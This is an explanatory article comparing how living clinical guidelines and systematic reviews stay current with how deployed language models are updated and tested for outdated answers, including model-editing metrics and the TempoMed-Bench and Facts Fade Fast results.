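# Keeping deployed language models current: lessons from living guidelines

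## What guidelines and models each have to keep current

A clinical practice guideline advises clinicians and patients on how to diagnose or treat a condition. A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and people ask it many of the questions that guidelines answer. Both contain statements that can become false or stop being good advice, for instance after the results of a new trial come out. Since the 2010s, some guideline developers have kept their guidelines current by updating one recommendation at a time, and they call these living guidelines. Companies that run language models have a similar task, but nobody can revise a model line by line.

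### From trials to recommendations

Medical guidelines start with studies. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare how the groups fare. In an observational study, they follow people who got their treatment for other reasons, so the groups may have differed from the start. In a systematic review, reviewers collect every study relevant to a stated question, using search and selection rules fixed beforehand, and where possible pool the results into one estimate of the effect. A panel then reads the review and writes a recommendation. *Living systematic reviews* (Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical guideline as containing several recommendations, each comparing alternative ways of managing a specific group of patients.

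After the review, the panel has to judge how far to trust the evidence before it makes a recommendation. Most panels use a framework called GRADE, which more than 100 organisations endorse, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. High certainty means that assessors are very confident the true effect is similar to the estimated one, and very low certainty means that the two probably differ markedly. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and observational evidence starts at low. Assessors then mark it down if the studies were prone to bias, imprecise, inconsistent with one another or only indirectly relevant to the question, or if unfavourable results probably went unpublished. Occasionally they mark it up, for example when the effect is very large. They rate each outcome, such as survival or pain, separately,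 and the overall rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision. Two competent people can rate the same evidence differently, so a panel can't use a formula to turn a new trial into a new recommendation.

A recommendation has a direction, for or against, and a strength. Panels make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional (or "weak") one when the balance is less clear (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 7*). When the evidence is low-certainty, the recommendation will be conditional in all but special circumstances.

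Guidelines indicate the strength of a recommendation through small differences in wording. In the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment of chronic lung allograft dysfunction*, "we recommend" means that all or almost all informed patients would follow the advice. "We suggest" means that most would, but a substantial number would not. A paraphrase that turns "suggest" into "recommend" changes the content, which matters for language models because they mostly paraphrase. A recommendation can also go out of date without changing direction, if better trials raise its certainty enough to justify "recommend" instead of "suggest".

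### What makes a guideline living

Guideline developers commonly revise a whole guideline at a set interval, such as every three years. Akl and colleagues point out that this wastes effort on recommendations whose evidence has not changed, while others stay wrong until the next revision. In a busy field, half of all reviews are out of date within about three years. *Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott and colleagues, 2014) proposed reviews that their authors would update online as new research appeared. The term "living systematic review" now usually means a systematic review with continuous searching and a stated rule for adding new evidence.

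Calling a review living is easier than keeping it current. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, the protocol for a survey of such reviews, counts a review as no longer living if an update takes three times as long as planned. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, remark that many never publish more than one update. Reviewers normally search often but rarely rewrite the review. For their own review, for the Cochrane network, Butler and colleagues searched every month and published three full updates in two years.

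A living guideline applies the idea to advice. Developers update each recommendation separately, so recommendations in one document have different dates. The Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) asks developers to state which recommendations are living and which are static, and to justify the choice. *Living evidence and guidelines*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), gives the usual criteria for making a recommendation living: the topic is a priority for clinical decisions, the present recommendation is uncertain, and relevant new evidence is likely soon.

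Akl and colleagues note that recommendations cannot always be treated as separate units. Advice to give treatment A may depend on advice to run test X first. If the panel changes its mind about the test, the treatment advice may have to change too, so both need to be living. Language models have the same difficulty with facts that follow from other facts.

### Where a language model's facts come from

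A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The weights come to encode facts as a by-product of this training. For example, a model that has processed many sentences about Paris becomes good at completing "the capital of France is". The weights contain no entry for France that an engineer could look up and correct. Once the developer releases the model, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model uses the same weights for every question.

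A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's help page for its Claude models, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, says a model "may not be aware of events" after that date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists both the end of the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, both dates are June 2026. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and training data that ends in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a single date, April 30, 2026.

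Neither kind of date guarantees that everything before it is covered. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested models on successive versions of clinical guidelines and found that accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest that this is because recent guidance appears less often in training text than older guidance, which other authors have had years to cite.

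The model's other source of facts is its input, which is all the text it receives along with a question. If the input includes a guideline published last week, the model can answer from it even though its weights contain nothing about it. The weights still determine how the model reads the guideline and what it does when the guideline conflicts with its training.

### One commitment, many wordings

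A guideline states its advice in one place, but a model generates a new answer each time. Keeping a model current therefore means updating its factual commitments, which are the claims its answers make about matters of fact, however they are worded.

A change in the treatment of rectal cancer, one of the examples in Guan and colleagues' dataset, illustrates the difference. In some patients, drugs or radiation given before surgery leave no detectable tumour, which is called a complete response. Doctors can then operate anyway, or monitor the patient closely and operate only if the cancer returns (watch-and-wait). In their 2021 guideline, the Spanish Society of Medical Oncology and two partner groups could not formally recommend watch-and-wait, and reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 version advises doctors to present it as an option to patients with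 a well-documented complete response, because outcomes are comparable to those of surgery.

People might raise this matter with a model in many ways:

- Can a patient whose rectal tumour has disappeared after chemoradiotherapy avoid the operation?
- My scans are clear but the surgeon still wants to operate. Do I have a choice?
- True or false: outside clinical trials, only specially selected patients should hear about watch-and-wait.
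- Write a one-page leaflet for patients with a complete response.

All four depend on the same commitment, but their up-to-date answers differ. The correct answer to the first is a qualified yes, and the correct answer to the true-or-false item is "false". The leaflet request contains no question, but the leaflet still either mentions watch-and-wait or leaves it out. A model could answer the first correctly and still write a leaflet that fits the 2021 guideline. Whoever updates the model has to change its output in all these cases, including for wordings that nobody thought to try.

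### Three ways to update a model

Model editing updates chosen facts in a trained model by making a small, targeted change to its weights or by adding a memory. The editor specifies a fact as a subject, a relation and a new object (for example, a country, "head of government" and a person's name), and an algorithm finds the change that makes the model produce the new object.

In retrieval augmentation, a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The operator updates the answers by updating the document collection, without changing the model's weights.

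Further training resumes the process that produced the model's weights. The developer can continue the original next-word training on newer text (continued pretraining) or train the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). Either method can change any weight in the model, though some forms of fine-tuning train only a small set of added weights.

### How to tell whether an update worked

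Researchers who study model editing have settled on four tests, which suit any of the three methods. Suppose that Brandt won an election last month and replaced Adler as prime minister. The developer updates the model with the question "Who is the prime minister?" and the answer "Brandt". The definitions below follow *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026).

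| Test | What it measures | Example | Passing answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Whether the model gives the new answer to the question used in the update | Who is the prime minister? | Brandt |
| Generalization | Whether the new answer survives rewording | Who runs the government there now? | Brandt |
| Locality | Whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same | What is the country's longest river? | Whatever the model answered before |
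| Portability | Whether the change carries over to facts that follow from it | What office does Brandt hold? Which party does the prime minister belong to? | Prime minister; Brandt's party |

Here f₀ is the model before the update and f₁ is the model after it. Reliability, generalization and portability are each the fraction of test questions x for which f₁(x) equals the correct new answer y. They differ only in which questions are used. Locality is the fraction of unrelated questions for which f₁(x) = f₀(x), whether or not the old answer was true. A model that named the wrong river before the update passes by naming the same wrong river afterwards. A high locality score therefore means that the update changed few unrelated answers, but those answers may still be wrong.

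Questions about the past are hard to fit into this scheme. The answer to "Who was prime minister last year?" is still Adler, and an update that replaces Adler with Brandt everywhere will get it wrong. The question is too close to the edited fact to count as unrelated, so a locality test could easily omit it. Medicine has many such questions, because clinicians have to judge old treatment decisions by the guidance of the time. After a good update to the rectal cancer advice, the model could still state what the 2021 guideline recommended.

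A small change to a guideline can have large consequences for portability. Guan and colleagues give the example of a Korean obesity guideline whose 2022 version defined obesity in adults as a body mass index of 25 or more. The 2024 version requires a further measure of excess fat, such as waist circumference, and then an assessment of related illness regardless of the index. One of their test questions describes a woman with an index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. She is not obese under the 2022 rule but has clinical obesity under the 2024 rule. A model that can recite the new definition but still classifies her by the old one meets the test of reliability but not portability.

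An update could also do well on all four tests and still leave the model worse at arithmetic or at following an argument, so Ren and colleagues check general capability separately, with sets of mathematical reasoning problems. Researchers use this check and the locality test to look for side effects, meaning unintended changes in a model's behaviour. Both check only a sample of that behaviour and miss any damage outside it.

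### The five parts of updating

Keeping a guideline or a model current takes five steps: noticing that something has changed, deciding whether to act, changing the text or the weights, testing whether the change did any damage, and recording the new version.

Guideline developers regularly search for evidence or events that could make a statement out of date, a process called surveillance. Publishing a new guideline does not change a model's fixed weights, so the model also needs surveillance from outside, covering far more subjects than any guideline panel does.

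Deciding when to update calls for an update trigger, a condition that starts an update. NHMRC advises guideline developers to set these thresholds in advance to avoid bias. In one approach it describes, the question goes to the panel if a new study is likely to affect the recommendation. Lesser studies go on a waiting list, which users can be told about. Akl and colleagues warn that frequent re-analysis produces more false positives and that a panel loses trust when it reverses itself, but that too high a threshold loses the benefit of a living guideline. A model's operator has to make the same judgement and also choose an update method.

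Guidelines and models differ most in how they are changed. A panel can rewrite one recommendation and leave the rest of the guideline alone. In a model, the parameters that help to produce the prime minister's name also help to produce many other answers, so changing them can alter those answers too. Retrieval partly solves this problem because an operator can replace one document and keep the rest, provided that the search system finds the new document and the model follows it.

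Guidelines are tested mainly through peer review and approval, and anyone can compare the old and new texts to see what changed. Developers can't compare two sets of model weights by reading them, so they have to question the model before and after an update.

The record shows users which version they have. Akl and colleagues want readers to be able to identify the latest version of a recommendation at once and still find those that a later version has replaced or withdrawn, along with the evidence tables and the names of the panel members. A model's version number gives much less information. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff, June 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, so a newer model does not necessarily have newer facts.

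## How living reviews and guidelines find new evidence and decide to update

### How fast reviews age

The best-known estimate of how long a systematic review stays current comes from Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* They took 100 reviews published from 1995 to 2005, each about a drug, device or procedure, and searched for later trials on the same questions. They recorded a signal for updating when new evidence changed the findings enough to justify a new version of the review. The median time from publication to a signal was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews had a signal within two years, 15% within one year, and 7% by the day of publication.

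These figures do not quite fit the simplest model, in which a current review has the same chance of going out of date each year. The share still current after t years is then e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly hazard. A median of 5.5 years gives e^(−5.5λ) = 0.5, so λ = ln 2 / 5.5, or about 0.126. Under this model, 1 − e^(−0.126) ≈ 12% of reviews would need updating within one year and 1 − e^(−0.252) ≈ 22% within two.

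| Time since publication | Observed | Constant hazard | 7% out of date at the start, then constant hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| 1 year | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| 2 years | 23% | 22% | 26% |
| 5.5 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The predictions for one and two years are close to the observed figures. With only 100 reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the one-year figure runs from 9% to 24%, so chance alone could produce a three-point gap. Chance can't explain the 7% at publication, because in this model every review starts out current.

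The model starts counting too late, because reviewers stop collecting evidence at their last search and then spend months writing, answering peer reviewers and waiting for publication. In this sample, the median time from the last search to a listing in the medical databases was 1.4 years. Among the 203 reviews in *How current are systematic reviews at the time of publication?*, the gap between search and publication ranged from 22 days to 1,606 days (more than four years). When Shojania and colleagues counted from the last search instead, only 4% of reviews had a signal within one year and 11% within two. The last column of the table roughly allows for the delay, and its figures are only two or three points higher than those observed.

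Language models have the same gap between knowledge cutoff and release that reviews have between last search and publication. A model's knowledge is already some months old when people start using it.

Reviews in cardiovascular medicine went out of date at roughly three times the rate of other reviews, and reviews whose trials disagreed with one another did so at about twice the rate. But nothing about a review at publication reliably predicted whether it would need updating within two years. Editors therefore can't set a safe expiry date in advance, and someone has to keep checking new evidence.

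### Choosing what to keep alive

Cochrane, an international network of researchers that has produced more than 6,000 systematic reviews, at first aimed to update each review whenever new evidence appeared. It later aimed for an update every two years, and then began updating reviews according to need and priority. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) concluded from this, in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, that nobody can sensibly keep every review up to date all the time. Even important reviews wait years to be updated. In late 2026, Cochrane was appealing on its *For authors* page for a new team to update a "key review" of over-the-counter cough medicines that covers evidence only up to 2012.

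Living mode therefore suits only a minority of reviews, and perhaps for only part of their lives. Cochrane (2019) requires a topic to meet all three of the criteria that NHMRC uses for living recommendations, and suggests ways to check them. Downloads and citations indicate roughly how much the question matters to decision-makers. The GRADE rating shows how certain the evidence is, and a high-certainty conclusion is unlikely to change. Clinical trial registries show which trials are in progress. If nobody is running a trial on a question, monthly searches won't help, even if the question is important and uncertain.

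The team also needs to be able to keep going, with a project manager, a search specialist and at least two people who can screen new studies every month, perhaps for years. Cochrane suspected that a living review might be cheaper over its lifetime than occasional large updates, but advised teams to budget cautiously because no research had compared the two.

The same kind of selection makes sense for a language model. The name of a prime minister might need a monthly check, and so might the standard treatment for a cancer that several large trials are studying, but the length of a river does not.

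### The monthly cycle

A living review starts from an ordinary systematic review with a recent search, which Cochrane calls the baseline review. In the protocol, the published plan for the review, the reviewers commit to how often they will search, when they will add what they find, when they will reconsider their methods and when the review will leave living mode. If they waited until a new trial came out to make these decisions, its result could sway them for or against an update.

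Reviewers then search the main databases and trial registries every month, and other sources, such as conference proceedings, less often. Registries are especially useful because they list trials that have no results yet, so reviewers know roughly what results to expect and when.

A surveillance search does not have to repeat the whole original search. The 2007 study tested five less laborious methods, and a combination of two did best. One used PubMed's feature for finding similar articles, starting from the three newest and three largest trials in the old review. The other was a simple subject search with a filter for studies of treatment. Together they found most of the evidence that mattered and left a median of 71 new records per review to read.

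Two people usually screen the records. They discard plainly irrelevant ones based on the title and abstract, and read the rest in full. They have to finish before the next month's batch arrives, and the batches tend to grow. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, written by reviewers who maintained a living review through the COVID-19 pandemic, recommends that teams expect more records with each update and plan their time realistically.

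AI tools can do some of the searching and screening, and Cochrane has published advice on when not to use them. A tool used for surveillance should let through too many papers rather than too few. A reviewer can dismiss an irrelevant paper in a few minutes, but nobody is likely to notice if the tool misses a relevant trial, because nobody reads the papers it discards.

What happens next depends on what the month's search has found:

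- **Nothing relevant.** The editor adds the new search date to a "What's New" table at the front of the review and leaves the text alone.
- **New studies that are unlikely to matter much.** The reviewers may set them aside for a later update, provided that the protocol has a rule for doing so and an editor approves. Readers can see how many studies are waiting.
- **Evidence that is likely to change the findings.** The reviewers start a full update. The table gives the number of new studies and the month in which the new version should appear.

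The monthly searches continue while an update is in progress, so a team may be answering peer reviewers about one version, analysing data for the next and screening studies for the one after that.

A living review can give the date of its last check separately from the date of its text. A review whose text is a year old can still be current, and a reader can see that somebody looked for new evidence last month and found nothing to change. A language model's answers don't come with the date they were last checked. If a model gives the same answer in June as it did in January, the user can't tell whether anyone has checked it in between.

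### Which evidence should trigger an update

Updates can be triggered by time or by events. With a time-based trigger, reviewers publish a new version at a fixed interval, whatever they have found. Cochrane allows this for topics with a lot of new research. In its first trial of living reviews, the review whose new evidence arrived fastest came out every four months. With an event-based trigger, reviewers update when they find something that is likely to change the conclusions. Cochrane prefers event-based triggers because they save work when there is little new evidence and bring important findings to readers sooner. However, it is difficult to define what counts as an event.

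Shojania's team drew up a list of events for their study, now usually called the Ottawa signals after the city where most of the team worked. Some of them are qualitative, and a reader can spot them in the text of a new trial, review or guideline:

- **Opposing findings:** the new source describes the treatment in terms opposite to the old review, for example as ineffective when the review called it effective.
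- **Substantial harm:** new evidence of harm calls the use of the treatment into question.
- **A superior treatment:** another treatment turns out to be clearly better than the one in the review.
- **A smaller but important change in effectiveness:** the treatment still works, but noticeably better or worse than the review suggested.
- **Wider use:** the treatment also helps a group of patients whom the review did not cover.
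- **An important caveat:** the benefit does not extend to some patients, or it fades with time.

Other Ottawa signals are quantitative. The reviewers add the new trials to the old analysis and check whether the result has gained or lost statistical significance, or whether the size of the effect has changed by at least half. For example, it is a signal if a drug's estimated reduction in deaths falls from 20% to 10%. These rules apply only to deaths and the main outcomes of the original review.

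Garner and colleagues thought such lists cover only part of the decision. Their 2016 checklist, which came out of a meeting of review authors, editors, statisticians and guideline developers, has three steps. Editors first ask whether the question still matters and whether the old review was sound. They then look for new studies, new information about old studies and new methods. Finally, they judge whether any of this would change the review's findings or credibility enough to make an update worth the effort.

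Asking first whether a question is still relevant can save a lot of work. In 2001, a Cochrane review led the World Health Organization to recommend a new formula for the salt solution that treats dehydration in children with diarrhoea. Countries everywhere adopted it, so the panel considered the question closed, and another trial would not matter. By contrast, the question of whether vitamin C helps with the common cold remained current because the public still wanted to know, even though there was good evidence that it had no important effect.

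Credibility can justify an update even when the conclusion stays the same. A Cochrane review had found that mass treatment for intestinal worms had little or no effect, and then a trial with two million children found no effect on deaths. The reviewers added it anyway, because readers would have distrusted a review that left out such a large trial. A better method can also change a conclusion without any striking new result. An older review of iron supplements in places with malaria reported "no significant difference" between iron and placebo, which could have meant either that iron was safe or that the trials were too small to tell. For the update, reviewers added a GRADE assessment and could state with high certainty that iron does not cause extra cases of malaria.

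Questions with a high certainty rating still need searches for new evidence. Steroids for women in premature labour were a famous success, and many researchers thought the question needed no more trials. In 2015, a large trial in low- and middle-income countries found that promoting the treatment there increased deaths among newborn babies. Reviewers who searched only where the evidence was weak would have missed this trial.

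Garner and colleagues concluded that "mechanical rules appear unworkable" for deciding when to update a review. Cochrane has no agreed numerical thresholds for living reviews either. Its reviewers consider whether the certainty rating or the direction of the effect has changed, and whether the new studies report a serious side effect or include a new group of patients.

Still, structured judgement can work fairly well. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* tested a method that combines a small literature search with expert opinion, comparing its predictions about 127 conclusions with what full updates later found. Agreement was good for 105 conclusions, fair for 21 and poor for one. Of the 85 conclusions the method had rated "still valid", 83 showed good agreement, but of the 27 rated "possibly out of date", 16 showed only fair agreement. So a quick check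 is good at identifying conclusions that still hold, while the doubtful ones need a fuller review. *Surveillance system assessing the need for updating systematic reviews*, by Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, describes a joint system from the Ottawa group and RAND, the American research institute where the expert-based method originated.

### From a changed estimate to a changed recommendation

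A review can change without changing the advice based on it, so a guideline panel must decide separately whether to update its recommendations. This is one reason living guidelines update one recommendation at a time. A panel can usefully ask whether a new trial overturns the advice to give a certain drug to a certain group of patients, but not whether it overturns a 200-page document. It can also write down beforehand what evidence would overturn a recommendation.

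Suppose that a review has pooled several trials of a drug and found a risk ratio for death of 0.85, meaning that patients on the drug were 15% less likely to die. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 1.03. Because this range includes 1, the drug may do nothing. Now a large trial reports a risk ratio of 0.88, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.99. The standard way to combine the two is to average the logarithms of the ratios and weight each by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. The standard errors are about 0.099 and 0.061, so the weights are about 103 and 270:

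ln(RR) = (103 × ln 0.85 + 270 × ln 0.88) / (103 + 270) ≈ −0.137

The new risk ratio is 0.87, with an interval from 0.79 to 0.96. The estimate has hardly moved, but the interval no longer includes 1, so the result has become statistically significant. This change is one of the Ottawa signals, so the review needs an update.

Whether the recommendation needs updating depends on what the new estimate means for patients. If 100 in every 1,000 patients die without the drug, the old estimate was 15 fewer deaths per 1,000, with a range from 30 fewer to 3 more. The new estimate is 13 fewer, with a range from 21 fewer to 4 fewer. Suppose the panel had decided in advance that the drug's side effects were worth accepting only if it prevented at least 10 deaths per 1,000. The best estimate met that threshold before the trial and still does, but the least favourable end of the range still falls short,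 so the panel might raise its certainty rating and keep the wording "we suggest". If the threshold had been 3 deaths per 1,000, the whole range would now meet it, and the panel would have a good case for changing "suggest" to "recommend".

The threshold thus depends on both the statistics and how the panel weighs benefits against harms, so a recommendation can go out of date without any new trial. NHMRC lists six situations that may call for an update. Three concern evidence or technology: new findings about the benefits and harms of existing treatments, the arrival of new treatments, and evidence that current practice is already as good as it can be, which makes the guideline unnecessary. The other three are changes in which outcomes people consider important, in how much they value those outcomes, and in the resources available for health care.

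A monthly search for trials will find little of that last group. If the price of a drug falls by 90%, a recommendation against it because of cost may be wrong the next day, even if no medical journal has published anything. Panels learn of such changes from patients, clinicians and health services. An operator who monitors a language model only by comparing its answers with new research papers would miss similar changes.

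### The risk of looking too often

Even if monthly searches are good, re-analysing the data every month raises the risk of false positives, which Akl and colleagues warned living guideline developers about.

Reviewers conventionally call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. This limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% for a single analysis, but the risk grows with repeated analyses. If a treatment does nothing and every analysis adds the same amount of new data, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two analyses, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. The increase slows down because each analysis reuses most of the data from the one before, but reviewers who kept adding data forever would eventually find a significant effect of a useless treatment.

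Only re-analysis raises the risk of a false alarm, so a monthly search that finds no new trials does not add to it. Cochrane's practice of searching monthly but rewriting rarely therefore limits the risk. A panel can reduce it further by acting only on changes that matter to patients, since many false alarms are small effects that have just reached statistical significance.

Event-based triggers introduce a different bias. Trials with striking results often come out first, and if these prompt the new analysis, reviewers will pool the data when the treatment looks better than it is. *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis* (Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways knowing trial results can distort a review. One remedy is to choose the time of the analysis before anyone knows the results. In a method called FAME, reviewers contact the trial teams, follow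 their progress and work out the earliest date by which enough patients will have finished for a reliable answer. The amount of evidence then triggers the analysis, regardless of what the evidence shows. Researchers have used FAME to evaluate treatments for prostate cancer.

Sequential methods correct for repeated testing. They come from clinical trials, where investigators often check the results early in case a treatment is clearly helping or killing people. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, they set a stricter threshold for the early looks. One common rule is the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. Under this rule, a trial with five equally spaced looks can stop at the first only if the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect) is below about 0.000005. The limit rises to about 0.0013 at the second look and 0.04 at the last. Statisticians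 have adapted the idea to reviews. They estimate how many patients a conclusive analysis would need, then set the threshold according to the fraction of that number who have taken part so far.

Cochrane discourages sequential methods for updated analyses unless the underlying studies form a series planned in advance (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024, *Updating a review*). There are good arguments for the restriction. The people who run a trial decide how often to analyze the data and can stop recruiting when they have an answer, but reviewers do not control how many future trials there will be or how large they are. The required number of patients depends on a guess about how large the effect is and how much it varies from trial to trial, so a different guess gives a different threshold. A guideline panel also mostly wants to know how large the effect is and how uncertain, and a verdict of "significant"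 or "not yet significant" does not help much with that.

These arguments are strongest for a review that reviewers update every few years, and weaker for a living review, where they know from the start that they will analyse the data many times. If they don't correct for the repeated analyses, they have to guard against premature conclusions by using GRADE to lower the certainty rating of results that rest on few patients. This helps, but it depends on judgement, and a panel in a hurry may be lenient.

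A newer approach, ALL-IN meta-analysis, doesn't fix the number of looks in advance. Trial teams share their patient data continuously, and Seidler and colleagues describe the method as a link between planned meta-analysis and living reviews. Each batch of data yields a score, and the analysts multiply the scores together as they arrive. If the treatment has no effect, each score averages at most 1, and the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. Establishing a real effect usually takes more patients than a single analysis at the end would. The method also needs close cooperation from the trial teams, which most reviewers don't have.

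Operators of language models can run into the same problem if they test a model on a small set of questions every day and act on every drop in the score, because some of the drops will be noise. They would do better to set a threshold for acting beforehand that allows for the number of tests.

### How often the work leads to a change

Much of the effort in surveillance goes into confirming that nothing has to change. NICE, which produces national guidelines for England, assessed 11,405 studies in 2021 and 13,181 in 2022 for its guideline on the long-term effects of COVID-19, and found no trigger for an urgent update in either year. This was a new disease with a fast-growing literature, the kind of topic that the criteria for living mode are meant to select. Many of the studies may have been useful to researchers without giving doctors a reason to act differently.

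A result like this is still useful, because clinicians can rely on advice that somebody has recently checked. But Butler and colleagues observed that many living reviews never get past their first update, perhaps partly because the people doing the screening see little result from their work. Cochrane's own evaluation was more encouraging. It covered five of its first living reviews and three from outside, and found the approach feasible and acceptable. However, it asked the people who produced the reviews, and they were still near the beginning. The pilot ran from 2017 to 2018, which was too short to show whether a team would still be screening every month in year five.

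Clear standards have also been slow to arrive. Cochrane published its handbook's first chapter on living reviews in November 2026, twelve years after Elliott and colleagues proposed the idea. The chapter covers when a living review is appropriate and how to conduct one. Teams should decide at the start what would end a living review, such as a settled answer or a lack of new trials, so that readers can tell a finished review from an abandoned one.

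## Measuring how out of date a model's answers are

To find out which of a model's answers are out of date, researchers ask it questions, many of which they now build from an old version of a document and the version that replaced it.

### From a changed document to a test question

The test-maker finds a statement that differs between the two versions and writes a multiple-choice question about it. The options are the old answer, the new answer and some wrong ones. The option a model picks shows whether its answer is current, outdated or simply wrong.

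Language models now do most of this work. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) automated it for successive versions of Wikipedia, and *DynaQuest* does the same with the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages, adding new questions periodically. For medicine, Guan and colleagues built TempoMed-Bench, the source of the rectal cancer and obesity examples above. They started with PubMed Central, a free archive of more than 7.5 million biomedical papers, and kept the 23,195 that had "guideline" in the title or article type. A language model discarded papers that were not official guidelines and looked for earlier versions by the same organisation on the same topic. This produced 3,411 guideline histories, many with only one earlier version. Where the archive had the full text of both versions, a model extracted the differences and a second model checked them, which left 721 differences, with one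 question for each.

The question about the Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2 has five options. The first is clinical obesity, which is correct under the 2024 guideline, and the second is no obesity, which was correct in 2022. Two more are wrong under both guidelines: diagnosing her by waist alone, and measuring her body fat but waiting for her BMI to reach 25. The last is "I do not know the answer". Guan and colleagues also asked each question with the options rearranged or relabelled, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

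### What TempoMed-Bench found

The table gives results for five of the 14 models, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the others and gives the outdated share of answers, excluding wrong and missing ones.

| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | Wrong under both | "Don't know" or unusable | Outdated share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 11.4 | 18 |
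| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 45.8 | 14 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 32 |

Accuracy alone would be misleading. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the five models, mostly because it declined to answer so often. When it chose between the old and new advice, it chose the old advice less often than the others did. Llama-3.1-8B had higher accuracy but gave outdated advice more than three times as often as GPT-4o.

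The wrong options help to separate outdated knowledge from guessing. GPT-5 chose the outdated option 15.1% of the time and the two wrong options 2.9% of the time, or about 1.4% each. If it had been guessing, and the wrong options were as plausible as the outdated one, it would have chosen all three about equally often. So most of its outdated answers probably come from the older guideline.

To test historical knowledge, Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the outdated option correct. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on the current questions. For example, a model that got 70% of the current questions right and kept half of that accuracy would get 35% of the historical ones right. The researchers suggest that training may cause models to forget older guidance. Another possible reason is that the questions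 were written with the newer guideline in mind. One sample question describes a radiotherapy department that wants to fill in its safety checklists automatically and whose staff are tiring of static lists. The correct answer for 2023 is a dynamic checklist with automatic fields. A reader could guess that from the description without knowing the guideline, but the same clues would suggest the wrong answer if the question asked about the earlier version.

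Another experiment had models judge whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model would accept the old statement until the update and the new one afterwards. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and the other three models never. This test is probably too strict. It requires a "yes" to the old statement for every year before the update, including 2000, but the oldest superseded guideline in the set dates from 2001.

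Guan and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of biomedical search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. They report changes of −3.15% to +14.14%, which are percentage points of accuracy:

| Model and tools | Current questions | Historical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 (−1.2) | 30.9 (+3.6) |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 (+1.1) | 29.6 (+2.2) |
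| GPT-5, no search | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 (+5.6) | 51.9 (+14.1) |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 (−3.2) | 43.6 (+5.9) |

The largest gain is therefore on questions about old guidelines, while search made little difference on questions about current advice. With about 700 questions, chance could produce a gap of roughly four points between two runs, and on the current questions only GPT-5's gain with ToolUniverse is clearly larger than that. The scores without search are also higher than in the main results (79.7% against 70.7% for GPT-5). Leaving out the "don't know" and unusable answers would account for almost exactly this difference, so the two tables should not be compared directly.

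The researchers think search helped so little because the tools returned conflicting documents. In their example, about follow-up after treatment for a stomach or bowel tumour, the model found the right guideline and still answered wrongly. But one of the tools had returned only the guideline's abstract, which doesn't include follow-up schedules, so the model may not have had the passage it needed.

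### Testing models on systematic reviews

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built a similar test from Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a question and labelled the review's conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". This gave 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the topics more than once, and the label changed for 512 of these. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer.

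They tested eight models, released between 2023 and January 2025, on the 512 changed questions. The share of answers that gave the outdated label ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures are higher than GPT-5's 15.1% on TempoMed-Bench, but they are hard to interpret because a model choosing at random among three labels would pick the outdated one a third of the time. An option that was wrong under every version could show how often the models were guessing, but the test doesn't include one.

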